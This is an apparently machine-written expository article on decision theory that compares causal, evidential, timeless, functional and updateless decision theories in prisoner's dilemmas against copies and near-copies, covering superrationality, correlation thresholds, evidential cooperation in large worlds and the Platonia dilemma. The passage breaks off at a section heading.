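# Choosing a decision procedure when other agents reason as you do: single and repeated decisions

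## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given its beliefs and desires. In most textbook problems, the way the agent reasons has no bearing on the rest of the world. Whether it rains, for example, has nothing to do with how someone decided to carry an umbrella. The problem changes when other agents reason in the same way. Two people who weigh the same considerations by the same method will tend to reach the same conclusion, even if they never meet, so each can learn something about the other's choice from her own. Decision theorists disagree about whether and how she should use that information when she chooses. Their disagreement affects which decision procedure an agent should have, where a decision procedure is the rule or algorithm the agent uses to turn what it knows into a choice.

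### One game against a copy

A small game shows the disagreement. Two players in separate rooms can each pay 1 to give the other 2. Paying is cooperating, and not paying is defecting. Each cell in the table gives the row player's result first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a version in which Bill and Rose each own a cap and would prefer the other's. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, the payoffs are those in the table with 1 added to every entry, because both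 players start with a cap. In exchange games like this one, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by exactly 1 whatever the other player does, and the other player's cooperation raises it by exactly 2 whatever the first player does. Not every prisoner's dilemma has this convenient property.

Now suppose the player in the other room is an exact copy of the first, with the same memories, values and way of reasoning, and has been given the same description of the game. They play once and cannot communicate, and neither cares how much the other gets. Should the first player pay?

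The argument for defecting goes case by case. If the copy pays, she gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If the copy doesn't pay, she gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting leaves her 1 better off in both cases, and nothing she does in her room can alter what happens in the other, so she doesn't need to know which case she is in. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, accepted this argument and held that defecting is rational however alike the two players are, and however certain they are of deciding alike.

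The argument for cooperating is that the copy reasons exactly as the player does, so it will reach the same conclusion. If she concludes that she should defect, so will the copy, and both get 0. If she concludes that she should cooperate, both get 1. She can't keep her money while the copy pays, which is the outcome that makes defection tempting, so she should cooperate and get 1 rather than 0.

Both arguments use the same payoffs and physical facts. In the first, the player imagines varying her own choice while the copy's choice stays fixed. In the second, she imagines the two choices varying together. The dispute is over which comparison she should make when she decides.

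### Superrationality

An exact copy is an extreme case, but Hofstadter (1985) argued that strangers could be in much the same position if they relied on reasoning alone. He made the argument in a June 1983 column for *Scientific American*, later collected in *Metamagical Themas*. His premise is that anyone who can follow a valid argument must accept its conclusion. If reason determines what to do in a symmetric game, it must therefore determine the same choice for every player, so either all rational players cooperate or all defect. Each player then only has to ask which of those two outcomes is better for her. Hofstadter compared the players to two schoolchildren in distant counties who, unsurprisingly, both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13.

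He called a group of reasoners superrational if they are rational, rely on one another's being rational, rely on one another's relying on it, and so on. In practice, superrational players assume that equally rational players in the same position will make the same choice, so each picks the choice that is best if all make it. In the game above, that choice is to cooperate.

The two players can't do better by randomising. If each independently cooperates with probability *p*, she pays *p* and receives 2*p* on average, so her net gain is *p*, which is largest when *p* is 1. Hofstadter did the same calculation for his own payoffs and also found cooperating with certainty best. In another of his examples, though, the players should randomise. Twenty people each receive an offer of a billion dollars, good only if exactly one of them replies. If they all reply, or all stay silent, nobody wins anything.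 The superrational course is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one particular face comes up, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody collects. Superrational players therefore choose in the same way but may end up doing different things.

Superrational players agree because each has found the right answer, whereas exact copies agree because of how they came to be, and would agree just as reliably on a mistake. Lewis similarly noted that his prisoners might be alike because they are both rational or because they are prone to the same irrationality. Superrationality also gives a player no guidance about someone who resembles her only somewhat, so she needs a general theory of choice for that case.

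### Four decision theories

Four such theories matter here. In all of them, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. They differ in what she should suppose about the copy when she imagines cooperating and when she imagines defecting.

Under **causal decision theory (CDT)**, an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. The player assigns some probability *q* to her copy cooperating. Her act has no effect on the copy, so she uses the same *q* for both options. Cooperating is worth *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−1), or 2*q* − 1, and defecting is worth 2*q*. Defecting is worth 1 more for every value of *q*, so an agent following CDT defects. Her copy also defects, and both get 0.

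**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** has a different rule: choose the act that gives the best expected outcome when you condition on performing it. To condition on an act is to work out what one would believe on learning that one had performed it. Writing *P*(C | C) for the probability that the copy cooperates given that the player does, and *P*(C | D) for the probability that it cooperates given that she defects, the two options are worth:

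- cooperating: *P*(C | C) × 1 + (1 − *P*(C | C)) × (−1)
- defecting: *P*(C | D) × 2 + (1 − *P*(C | D)) × 0

Against an exact copy, the first probability is 1 and the second is 0. Cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting is worth 0, so the agent cooperates.

**Timeless decision theory (TDT)** comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. It tells an agent to update on what she has observed, then choose as if she were setting the output of the computation she runs, wherever it runs. The player treats her deliberation as a calculation with one correct result, which will be the same in both rooms. If the result is "cooperate", both players pay and she gets 1. If it is "defect", she gets 0. So she cooperates. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) presented the theory as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality. Its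 successor is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, described as choosing the output of one's decision procedure that causes the best outcome. By their account, CDT chooses the physical act that causes the best outcome, and EDT chooses the act that would be the best news.

EDT and TDT give the same verdict here for different reasons. An EDT agent counts any correlation between her act and the world, whatever its source, if it remains after she accounts for everything else she knows. A TDT or FDT agent counts a correlation only if something in the world depends on the output of her computation. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the distinction with pocket calculators. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function. If both are also pink, that is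 a coincidence, and buying a green one in Paris instead would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

Under **updateless decision theory (UDT)**, proposed by Wei Dai, an agent chooses the policy that was best by its prior beliefs and follows it whatever it then observes. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) treats the agent as a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. Any larger program that calls this program, or a logically equivalent one, with the same input gets the same output. The agent looks for all the places where such calls occur and picks the output that gives the best overall result. In the game, both rooms call the same program with the same input. Returning "cooperate" yields 1 and returning "defect" yields 0, so the agent cooperates.

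### Acts and policies

The definition of UDT refers to a policy, while the definitions of CDT and EDT refer to an act. An act is one thing done at one moment. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The player in the game above observes nothing before she chooses, so for her choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act.

They differ if the rules change so that a coin toss decides which player moves first and the second player sees the first one's move. A player may then be in any of three situations: moving first, moving second after the other has paid, or moving second after the other has refused. She has two possible actions in each situation, so she has eight policies.

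Suppose both copies follow the same policy. If they pay when moving first and pay in return when the other has paid, each ends up with 1. If they pay when moving first but keep the money when moving second, the first mover ends up with −1 and the second with 2, an average of 0.5. If they always refuse, each gets 0. No policy averages more than 1, so before the coin lands the player would like to be someone who pays in return.

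Then the coin lands, she moves second, and the other agent has already paid. She ends with 2 if she keeps her money and 1 if she pays. An agent following CDT keeps the money. So does an agent following EDT, because she has already seen the other's move and her own act gives her no further evidence about it. An agent following UDT pays, because paying was part of the best policy according to her initial beliefs. The UDT page on LessWrong, a discussion site, describes such an agent as behaving as though it had made every commitment it would have liked to make beforehand.

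David Hume described the same predicament in the eighteenth century, with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help, but neither expects the other to return the favour, so both lose their harvests.

Choosing between policies doesn't by itself lead a player to cooperate with a copy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which restates these theories as diagrams of cause and effect, makes this point about the simultaneous game. A player who compares whole policies but treats the copy's policy as fixed will defect. She cooperates only if she instead treats the copy's policy as a logical consequence of her own. UDT includes both policy choice and this logical link. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses among policies, though they define the theory in terms of actions for simplicity.

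### What "acausal" means

Acausal reasoning means considering what one's choice implies about agents or events it does not causally affect. None of the four theories involves telepathy or influence running backward in time, though the word "acausal" can suggest either.

Hofstadter dealt with the suspicion by imagining a pile of sealed envelopes that hold other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. Someone gets 49, checks her work, and corrects her answer to 39. She now believes the envelopes contain 39s rather than 49s, although their contents haven't changed. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, used two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who reads 56,088 on the first knows what the second shows before light could travel between them, even though no signal has passed.

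The timing of the choices doesn't matter either. Lewis pointed out that his prisoners might choose at the same time or one after the other, so long as neither choice affects the other. Both of the original arguments would still apply if the copy had sealed its decision in an envelope last week.

Acausal reasoners make a positive claim that has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker is that a player's choice is evidence of what the other will do, and that she should weigh it as evidence. Lewis could grant the first half, since he allowed that the players might be certain of deciding alike, but he denied that this gave them any reason to cooperate. The stronger claim is that her choice in some sense determines the other's. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) coined the term "quasi-cause" for this. He wrote that someone with a true double elsewhere in the universe can quasi-cause the double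 to throw a stone by throwing one herself. He added that this isn't true causation, but thought it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. EDT needs only the weaker claim, while TDT relies on something close to the stronger one, in which the shared computation determines both choices.

### Three things "repeated" can mean

A single round against a copy is the simplest case, but most real situations involve some kind of repetition. Writers use "repetition" for three different arrangements, and a reason to cooperate in one may not apply in another.

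In game theory, a repeated game is one that the same players play more than once, each following one policy from start to finish. That policy has to cover every possible history of play. With two moves available and two rounds to play, it must specify an opening move and a response to each of the four ways the first round could go, which makes thirty-two possible policies. Unlike in a single-round game, each player sees what the other has done and can reward or punish it. Cooperating now may cause the other player to cooperate later, so even a CDT agent can have a reason to cooperate. Hofstadter deliberately excluded this from his own game, which had one round and gave players no opportunity to learn how anyone else was inclined to play.

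Alternatively, the agent may face the choice of procedure repeatedly, deciding between rounds whether to keep using its current decision theory. Suppose a player adopted UDT before the coin toss, and now moves second and has the other player's payment. If she can reconsider which theory to follow, she can notice that CDT would leave her with 2, while UDT would leave her with 1. Whether she pays depends on whether her earlier choice still holds. She could have prevented this reconsideration by binding herself, that is, by fixing her later choices so that they cannot change.

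Finally, a single round can be one of many because other agents simulate or predict it. Lewis considered simulation the prime example of a predictive process: the predictor makes a replica of someone, puts it in a replica of her predicament, and watches what it does. The replica could be a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, as long as it matched her in the respects that matter. If others simulate a player a thousand times, she plays only once, but her decision procedure runs a thousand and one times, and every faithful simulation gives the same answer she does. As in a long repeated game, one policy governs many occasions, but the runs need not happen in sequence, and nobody has to remember an earlier round or retaliate for it.

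### The order of the steps

An agent in this position must settle several questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. It must first estimate how closely the other agent's choice correlates with its own, since few agents ever face an exact copy. It can use that estimate to pick a policy for one round. It can then work out what changes when the same players continue for many rounds, when the other party is a predictor offering a deal, and when simulations turn one round into many. It needs these results to compare decision procedures by the policies they lead to, and to choose one. Finally, it must decide whether it may reconsider that choice in later rounds.

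## Judging how far another agent's choice goes with yours

For a player who uses EDT, how closely the other agent's choice goes with her own decides whether paying is worthwhile.

### The threshold in a single round

Dependence, written *r*, is the chance that the other cooperates given that the player does, minus the chance that the other cooperates given that she defects:

*r* = *P*(C | C) − *P*(C | D)

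In the running game, an EDT agent values cooperating at 2*P*(C | C) − 1 and defecting at 2*P*(C | D). The difference is 2*r* − 1, where *r* = *P*(C | C) − *P*(C | D), so she cooperates when *r* exceeds 1/2. If cooperating means paying *c* to give the other player *b*, the difference is *br* − *c*, and she cooperates when *r* exceeds *c*/*b*.

How cooperative the other player is overall doesn't affect which choice is better, but only because cooperating reduces a player's own payoff by the same amount whatever the other does. Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability 0.9 if she does and 0.5 if she doesn't. The difference, *r*, is only 0.4, and she expects 0.8 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. With a less cooperative partner, whose probabilities are 0.6 and 0.05, *r* is 0.55 and she does better by cooperating (0.2 against 0.1).

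It is often easier to think about how reliably the two choices match. If the other agent matches her with probability *p* whichever way she chooses, then *P*(C | C) is *p* and *P*(C | D) is 1 − *p*. So *r* is 2*p* − 1, and *p* must exceed 3/4.

| Chance of a match (*p*) | Dependence (*r*) | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Cooperate |
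| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Cooperate |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Defect |

In the last row, the other player is still more likely than not to do what she does, but not likely enough to make paying worthwhile.

The *r* needed to justify cooperating falls as the benefit grows relative to the cost. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes two embezzlers who can each either let a payment of $1 million go to the other or divert $1,000 to herself. The cost is a thousandth of the benefit, so an *r* above 0.001 is enough. If matches are more likely after one choice than after the other, Lewis's method is to average the two rates, and here the average only has to exceed 50.05%. An EDT agent should therefore cooperate even if she expects a match 20% of the time when she cooperates and 90% of the time when she defects. She will probably get nothing if she cooperates, but her chance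 of the million is then 20%, compared with 10% if she defects.

Biologists use an inequality of the same form. Hamilton's rule predicts that animals will help relatives when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so the rule predicts that they will cooperate when *b* is more than 2*c* (*Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations*). In the running game, *b* is exactly 2*c*, so siblings would be exactly at the threshold. Skyrms argued in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's EDT formula is the right one for calculating expected fitness when similar organisms tend to meet. Unlike relatedness, which is a fact about a population, *r* is one player's belief about one opponent.

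### Where dependence comes from

Because *r* is a belief, a player can't calculate it directly from a record of past agreement. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, points out that if two similar agents made the same decision every time, the data would show no correlation, because their decisions never varied. The player needs some reason to think that if she chose differently, she would find that the other agent had also chosen differently.

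The best reason to expect another agent to choose as you do is that you both run the same program on the same input. Small differences matter little if they don't affect the reasoning. In Oesterheld's examples, one near-copy has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third reads the instructions in a different font. These differences should have little effect on whether they pay.

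Agents that are not copies can come to resemble each other in two ways, according to Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They may share a creation process, as AI systems built on one base model do, or organisms with common genes. Or they may have arrived separately at similar solutions to the same task. The paper describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, so that each choice they make is also data about others like them. It proves that if such an agent starts out favouring simpler hypotheses about the universe, it will always expect some dependence between its own policy and its surroundings, because a universe containing two similar agents takes less information to describe than one containing two unrelated agents. The theorem guarantees only that the dependence is positive, which is a long way from guaranteeing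 that it exceeds 1/2. (Similarity can also affect behaviour in practice: *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that similarity scores can induce language models to cooperate.)

A shared culture or education is much weaker ground, as Neal's model shows. Suppose the player regards herself and her opponent as two typical members of one population, and doesn't know what fraction of it cooperates. Her own choice is then a sample of one. If she already knows as much as she would from watching *m* earlier players, half of whom cooperated, then *r* is 1/(*m* + 1). The embezzlers can have seen nearly a thousand such cases and still have reason to cooperate under EDT. In the running game, EDT justifies paying only if *m* is less than 1. Two earlier cases reduce *r* to 1/3, and ten reduce it to 1/11. So a player who knows much about how people behave in this game can't justify paying on the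 ground that the other is a person like her, and needs to know that they reason alike.

Other information about the opponent lowers *r* in the same way. Oesterheld imagines twenty people replying by post to one of Hofstadter's games. A postal worker has been reading the replies for years and can predict them almost perfectly. She tells one player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. If the player believes this, his own reply hardly changes what he expects the others to do. Seeing the other player's earlier moves can also weaken the dependence.

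She also has to ask which features of her choice the other is likely to share. Oesterheld's rule is that an act done only for a particular reason is no evidence about agents who don't care about that reason. If she cooperates because she accepts the argument for superrationality, her choice is evidence only about other people who accept it. A player called Dennis also doesn't gain by adopting the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". He exempts himself because he wants more money, and the same reason would lead a player called Dana to exempt Dana.

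### Whether self-knowledge removes the dependence

Some philosophers think that careful introspection would bring *r* down to zero. Their argument began as a defence of EDT against a medical example, which Oesterheld takes from Yudkowsky. A gene makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses: 89% of carriers who chew die of them, compared with 99% of carriers who don't, and among non-carriers the figures are 8% and 11%. But most chewers are carriers, so chewers as a group die far more often than non-chewers. EDT seems to give the terrible advice to avoid gum, because chewing would be evidence that one has the gene.

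The defence is that the gene presumably works by producing a craving. Someone who notices the craving (the "tickle") already has evidence that she carries the gene, and chewing gives her no further evidence, so EDT permits it. But the same reasoning can undermine the case for cooperation. If whatever makes two players alike works through their inclinations, and a player knows her own inclinations, then her act gives her no further evidence about the other player, and she should defect.

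Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, traces the general version to Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey. Eells argued that a common cause can affect a rational person's choice only by affecting her beliefs and desires, so once she knows them, the correlation should disappear. Jeffrey added that only the beliefs and desires she has when she finishes deliberating count.

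It isn't obvious that deliberation would get her there. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent becomes more inclined towards whichever act currently looks better, while the correlation shrinks as she becomes surer what she will do. He applied the model to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a visible thousand behind. Lewis had shown that this problem has the same structure as a prisoner's dilemma, so the model also applies to the running game. Suppose *r* is above 1/2 while the player is undecided. She leans towards cooperating, and as she leans further, *r* falls. When *r* reaches 1/2, the two acts look equally good and she stops, still unsure. Huttegger replies that a sensible person wouldn't stop thinking just because two options were tied, since there is still a correlation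 to explore. In his model she continues until no correlation remains, and ends up certain that she will take both boxes, which corresponds to defecting. He doesn't claim that this always happens, and thinks EDT and CDT can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

Huttegger assumes that reflection will eventually eliminate the correlation, but the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in a passage Neal quotes, gives a reason to doubt this. Two players may share a way of deliberating as well as a set of inclinations. Even if a player knows her inclinations at every stage so far, she can find out where her deliberation will end only by deciding. This reply seems right when the other player is an exact copy. A player who notices that she is strongly inclined to cooperate knows that her copy is too, but if she changes her mind at the last moment, so does the copy, and *r*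 is still 1. The tickle argument is much stronger when the resemblance is a matter of temperament. If two people are alike mainly in being generous, and one already knows she is generous, she should take that knowledge into account when estimating *r*, which may well be close to zero.

### Whether a correlation is a reason to act

A causal decision theorist can accept a high value of *r* and still defect, on the ground that the correlation doesn't mean one agent's choice influences the other's. Neal argues for this by comparing how much money cooperators and defectors end up with. If members of one population are paired at random, cooperators earn less on average than defectors, by exactly the cost of cooperating. Cooperators can earn more only if the population contains several groups that cooperate at different rates, and people are paired with others from their own group.

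Suppose two equally large groups play the running game. In one, 90% of people cooperate, and in the other 10% do. Someone who cooperates is probably from the first group, and so is her partner, which makes *P*(C | C) 0.82. Similarly, *P*(C | D) is 0.18, so *r* is 0.64. Cooperators average 0.64 and defectors 0.36, as EDT predicts. Within each group, however, defectors average 1 more than cooperators, with 1.8 against 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 against −0.8 in the second. Cooperators do better overall because most of them were born into the first group, and cooperating doesn't move anyone into it.

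An EDT agent can answer that she doesn't know which group she is in, and that her choice is her best evidence about it. Neal agrees that it is evidence, but denies that producing good news about something she can't control is a reason to act. He gives an example where acting for that reason looks plainly strange. A conscientious liberal voter knows that most conscientious people are conservative, and she takes her own decision about whether to vote as a sign of what other conscientious people will do. Under EDT, she should stay at home, because her voting would be evidence of a high conservative turnout.

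The objection is less convincing when the other agent is a copy. In Neal's groups, a player can coherently imagine choosing differently while her partner's choice stays the same. But Oesterheld notes that if two copies decide deterministically in identical situations, they decide the same way in every possible world. So a causal decision theorist who holds the copy's choice fixed, as Lewis did, relies on outcomes she knows cannot occur.

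### Nearly identical agents and FDT

Under TDT and FDT, an agent ignores the correlation in Neal's groups, as she ignores the one due to the gum-chewing gene, but counts the correlation between copies. Instead of *r*, an FDT agent therefore needs to estimate how much more likely the other agent would be to cooperate if the computation she is running returned "cooperate" rather than "defect". This number equals *r* for an exact copy, but can be very different from *r* for an agent who is almost a copy.

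The LessWrong post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that FDT's cooperation is fragile because no real agent can carry out an ideal decision theory exactly. Real agents take shortcuts to save time and computing power, and two agents will almost certainly take slightly different ones. They then run different computations, even though both derive from the same ideal. When either agent imagines setting the output of its own computation, the other's output stays the same, so the usual case for defecting applies and both defect.

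If the agents condition on their choices instead, they can still cooperate. An agent who learns that her own approximation returned "cooperate" gets evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and so about what the other approximation returned. In the post, each approximation follows the ideal with some probability, independently of the other. If that probability is 0.9 and the agent initially thinks the ideal theory equally likely to recommend either act, the two approximations match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. This makes *r* 0.64, and an agent who conditions will cooperate. If the probability is 0.8, they match 68% of the time, *r* is 0.36, and she defects. She is indifferent when the probability is about 0.85. An agent who intervenes on her own computation assigns no dependence in any of these cases. An agent who conditions also gets no evidence if she already knows what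 the ideal theory recommends, for the same reason that chewing is uninformative when the craving is known.

A defender of FDT might say that the two agents could be running the same computation. In the running game, the chance of that would have to be above 1/2, and the post argues that it is far lower because there are so many ways to approximate a theory. Another suggestion is that agents could follow the ideal exactly in simple problems like this one and approximate it elsewhere, but the post answers that they would need to draw the line between simple and hard problems in exactly the same place. It also doesn't help if each agent pretends that her output is the ideal theory's output, because each then expects the other to do the same and therefore cooperate, and takes advantage of this by defecting.

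The post quotes *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper defending FDT, in which an agent cooperates because her twin runs "a close approximation of" her algorithm. The post objects that the paper doesn't explain why a close approximation is enough. One reader suggested that agents include computations in their picture of the world to help predict what follows from their decisions, so they may describe a computation as coarsely as is useful. Two slightly different programs could then count as one. But FDT has no agreed rule for how coarse the description should be. Until it does, the post's objection is a serious problem for the version that intervenes, though it doesn't show that EDT is correct. The post claims only that conditioning is preferable for anyone who already wants a theory that cooperates with similar opponents. It also concedes that agents who start from different basic principles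 may be too weakly correlated for either version to cooperate.

### Agents beyond reach

The definition of *r* doesn't require the two agents to be able to meet. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) observes that even evidential reasoners who never interact can cooperate. Oesterheld applied this idea to the whole universe. The universe is probably vast and may be infinite, so it probably contains many agents who think about such choices much as we do. Some of them will have different values from ours and care about what happens in places they can't affect.

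An agent who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little of it remains. She can use her resources either to reduce suffering by one more unit or to create 100 units of what other agents value, such as art or exploration. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art has more than enough of it nearby and could relieve a great deal of suffering with few resources. If the two reason alike, each one's choice to serve the other's values is evidence that the other does the same, and both do better by choosing this way. Researchers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, lists work up to 2025 in its *Overview* of the subject but notes that the topic is not currently one of its research priorities.

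Oesterheld doesn't expect strong correlations, and he thinks people on Earth usually know too much about each other for the argument to apply. He relies instead on the number of agents being very large. Suppose 99.99% of agents are not correlated with the player, but a billion are. If her cooperating makes each of those billion 1% likelier to cooperate, she should expect ten million more cooperators. If they decide more or less independently, a large number of extra cooperators is close to certain, so the argument doesn't depend on a tiny chance of a huge benefit.

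Large numbers alone are not enough, however. Suppose the billion agents play the running game for their own bank balances, and each can pay 1 to give 2 to one of the others at random. The player's expected share of ten million extra gifts is a hundredth of a gift, worth 0.02, which doesn't cover the cost of 1. She would expect the same return against a single opponent with an *r* of 0.01.

A large number of agents can make cooperation worthwhile even when *r* is small, if agents share values and care about results wherever they occur. Suppose half the billion agents have the player's values, half have another set, and each can give up 1 unit by its own values to create 2 by the other set. With *r* at only 0.01 for each agent, if she cooperates, so do five million more agents in each half. Those in the other half create ten million units of what she values, while those in her own half give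 up five million. The net gain is five million units, so her own sacrifice of 1 hardly matters.

She now has to compare two dependences instead of using the old threshold. If her choice made agents in her own half 1% more likely to cooperate but those in the other half only 0.4% more likely, she would gain four million units and lose five million. Because the halves are equal in size, she gains by cooperating only if her dependence with the other half is more than 1/2 of her dependence with her own, and 1/2 is again cost divided by benefit. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, derives a general condition of this kind. In a large enough population, the agent can ignore her own contribution. She weights the possible gains by the probability she assigns to others holding each of the other sets of values, and the losses by the probability she assigns to their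 sharing hers. She also has to discount each group by the chance that its members don't reason as she does. If she is sure that everyone correlated with her shares her values, she has nothing to gain from trading.

That last possibility threatens the argument, because the agents who reason most like her may also want what she wants. Oesterheld replies that a decision theory can serve almost any goal, so agents with very different values should arrive at similar ways of choosing. This is plausible, but the case depends on it, and nobody has observed the minds it describes. He has a stronger argument against the worry that distant agents might tend to do the opposite of what she does. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. In a large group, the average correlation can be strongly positive but can't be more than slightly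 negative.

The player must also guess what the others want. Oesterheld lists several conditions. The others must care about the state of the world, not just their own actions or experiences, and that concern must extend to the player's part of it. She must be able to understand their values well enough to act on them and have some way to promote them, and everyone must be better off if all do the same. He suggests looking for evidence of their values in what humans want for distant places and times, and in which values biological and cultural evolution would tend to produce anywhere. He cites surveys in which people judged social changes mainly by whether they would make future people more caring and moral, but treats these as an illustration rather than a guide to action.

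Small errors about what other agents value could do a lot of harm. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile: a future that satisfied nearly all of them but left out our dislike of boredom might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever. Oesterheld thinks the danger is smaller here, since a near miss may still please some other group of cooperators, provided that agents' actual values lie close together rather than in a few scattered clusters.

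Even a player who knew everyone's values would have to guess which bargain the others had in mind. Treutlein uses the concept of a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about everyone's choices under which each agent's choice is the best one for it, given what that choice implies about the others' choices. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is one example. He proves that any definite plan qualifies if it leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be in an ordinary equilibrium, where each agent takes the others' choices as fixed. There are usually many such plans, and the agents cannot discuss which one to follow.

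## Choosing a policy for a single round

In the running game, two players who are sure to choose alike only have to compare getting 1 each with getting 0 each. In other games, the players may do best by acting differently, or may disagree about which outcome is best. They then need a joint plan as well as the knowledge that their choices are linked, and each has to work out the plan alone.

### Hofstadter's method for symmetric games

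Hofstadter's argument applies to symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and would swap payoffs if they swapped places. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, states Hofstadter's method exactly. The payoffs are in a table that lists the options in the same order for both players, so the outcomes in which both do the same thing lie on the diagonal. Superrational players consider only these outcomes and pick the one with the highest payoff. They agree on which one that is because two players who do the same thing in a symmetric game get the same amount. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, use this fact to prove that every symmetric game with finitely many options has at least one superrational outcome.

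In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, each loses 10. If only one swerves, she loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, nobody gains or loses. Superrational drivers expect to make the same choice, so they compare −10 with 0 and swerve.

This works because each driver assumes that the other will do whatever she does. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes a decision procedure, called SADT, in which each driver instead assumes that the other will respond to her policy. The best response to someone who always goes straight is to swerve, so a driver using SADT goes straight and expects her copy to swerve. Her copy reasons the same way, so both go straight and crash.

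### The Platonia dilemma

Sometimes every outcome in which all the agents make the same choice is bad. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, twenty people are offered a billion dollars, which is paid only if exactly one of them replies. They can instead all choose the same probability of replying.

Suppose each of *n* people replies with probability *p*, independently of the others. A particular person is the only one to reply with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), and there are *n* people it could be, so the chance that exactly one replies is

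*np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − *p* = (*n* − 1)*p*, so *p* = 1/*n*. With twenty people, each should reply with probability 1/20. The chance of exactly one reply is 20 × 1/20 × (19/20)^19, or about 37.7%. There is a 35.8% chance that nobody replies and a 26.4% chance that two or more do. The chance of success would fall to 27% if each person used 1/10 instead, and to 31% if each used 1/40.

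Each person can expect about $18.9 million, which is far better than nothing but well short of the $50 million they would average if somebody always collected. They lose the difference because they have no way to tell themselves apart. If the invitations had been numbered from 1 to 20, everyone could have followed the policy "reply if your number is 1", and exactly one person would certainly have replied. All twenty would still have reasoned identically, and would have acted differently only because they had seen different numbers.

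### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

To find a plan like that, an agent has to compare whole policies, and the original version of UDT didn't do this. LessWrong's page *Updateless Decision Theory* sets out EDT and two versions of UDT side by side. Let *S* be the agent's decision procedure, so that *S*(*o*) is the act it returns after observing *o*. Let *U* be the agent's payoff, and let *E*(*U* | …) be the payoff it expects given whatever follows the bar. The three rules are then:

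- **EDT:** choose the act *a* with the highest *E*(*U* | *S*(*o*) = *a*, and *o* has occurred).
- **UDT 1.0:** choose the act *a* with the highest *E*(*U* | *S*(*o*) = *a*).
- **UDT 1.1:** find the policy π with the highest *E*(*U* | *S* = π), then perform π(*o*).

UDT 1.0 differs from EDT in dropping the observation. The agent still uses *o* to identify which output she is choosing, but she doesn't treat it as news about the world. That is why, when a coin decides who moves first in the running game, an EDT agent who moves second keeps the other's payment, while a UDT 1.0 agent pays in return if she expects her procedure to pay when it moves first. (The same step leads her to pay in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for money after a coin toss she has already lost.)

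This goes wrong when the best act after one observation depends on what the procedure would do after another. In the LessWrong page's example, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. The experimenter simulates what she would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and pays her nothing if the two answers differ.

She should ask for $20 on both results. But suppose she follows UDT 1.0, sees heads, and thinks there is a probability *q* that her procedure returns "$10" on tails. If she treats that output as independent of the one she is now choosing, asking for $10 is worth 10*q* and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − *q*), so she asks for $10 whenever *q* is more than 2/3. If she sees tails and is equally confident that her procedure returns "$10" on heads, she asks for $10 then too. Her expectation is then correct, but she gets $10 less than if she had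 asked for $20 on both results.

An agent following UDT 1.1 compares four policies. Always asking for $10 is worth 10, always asking for $20 is worth 20, and the two policies that give different answers are worth nothing. So she asks for $20, whatever she used to believe about herself.

### Two copies who must differ

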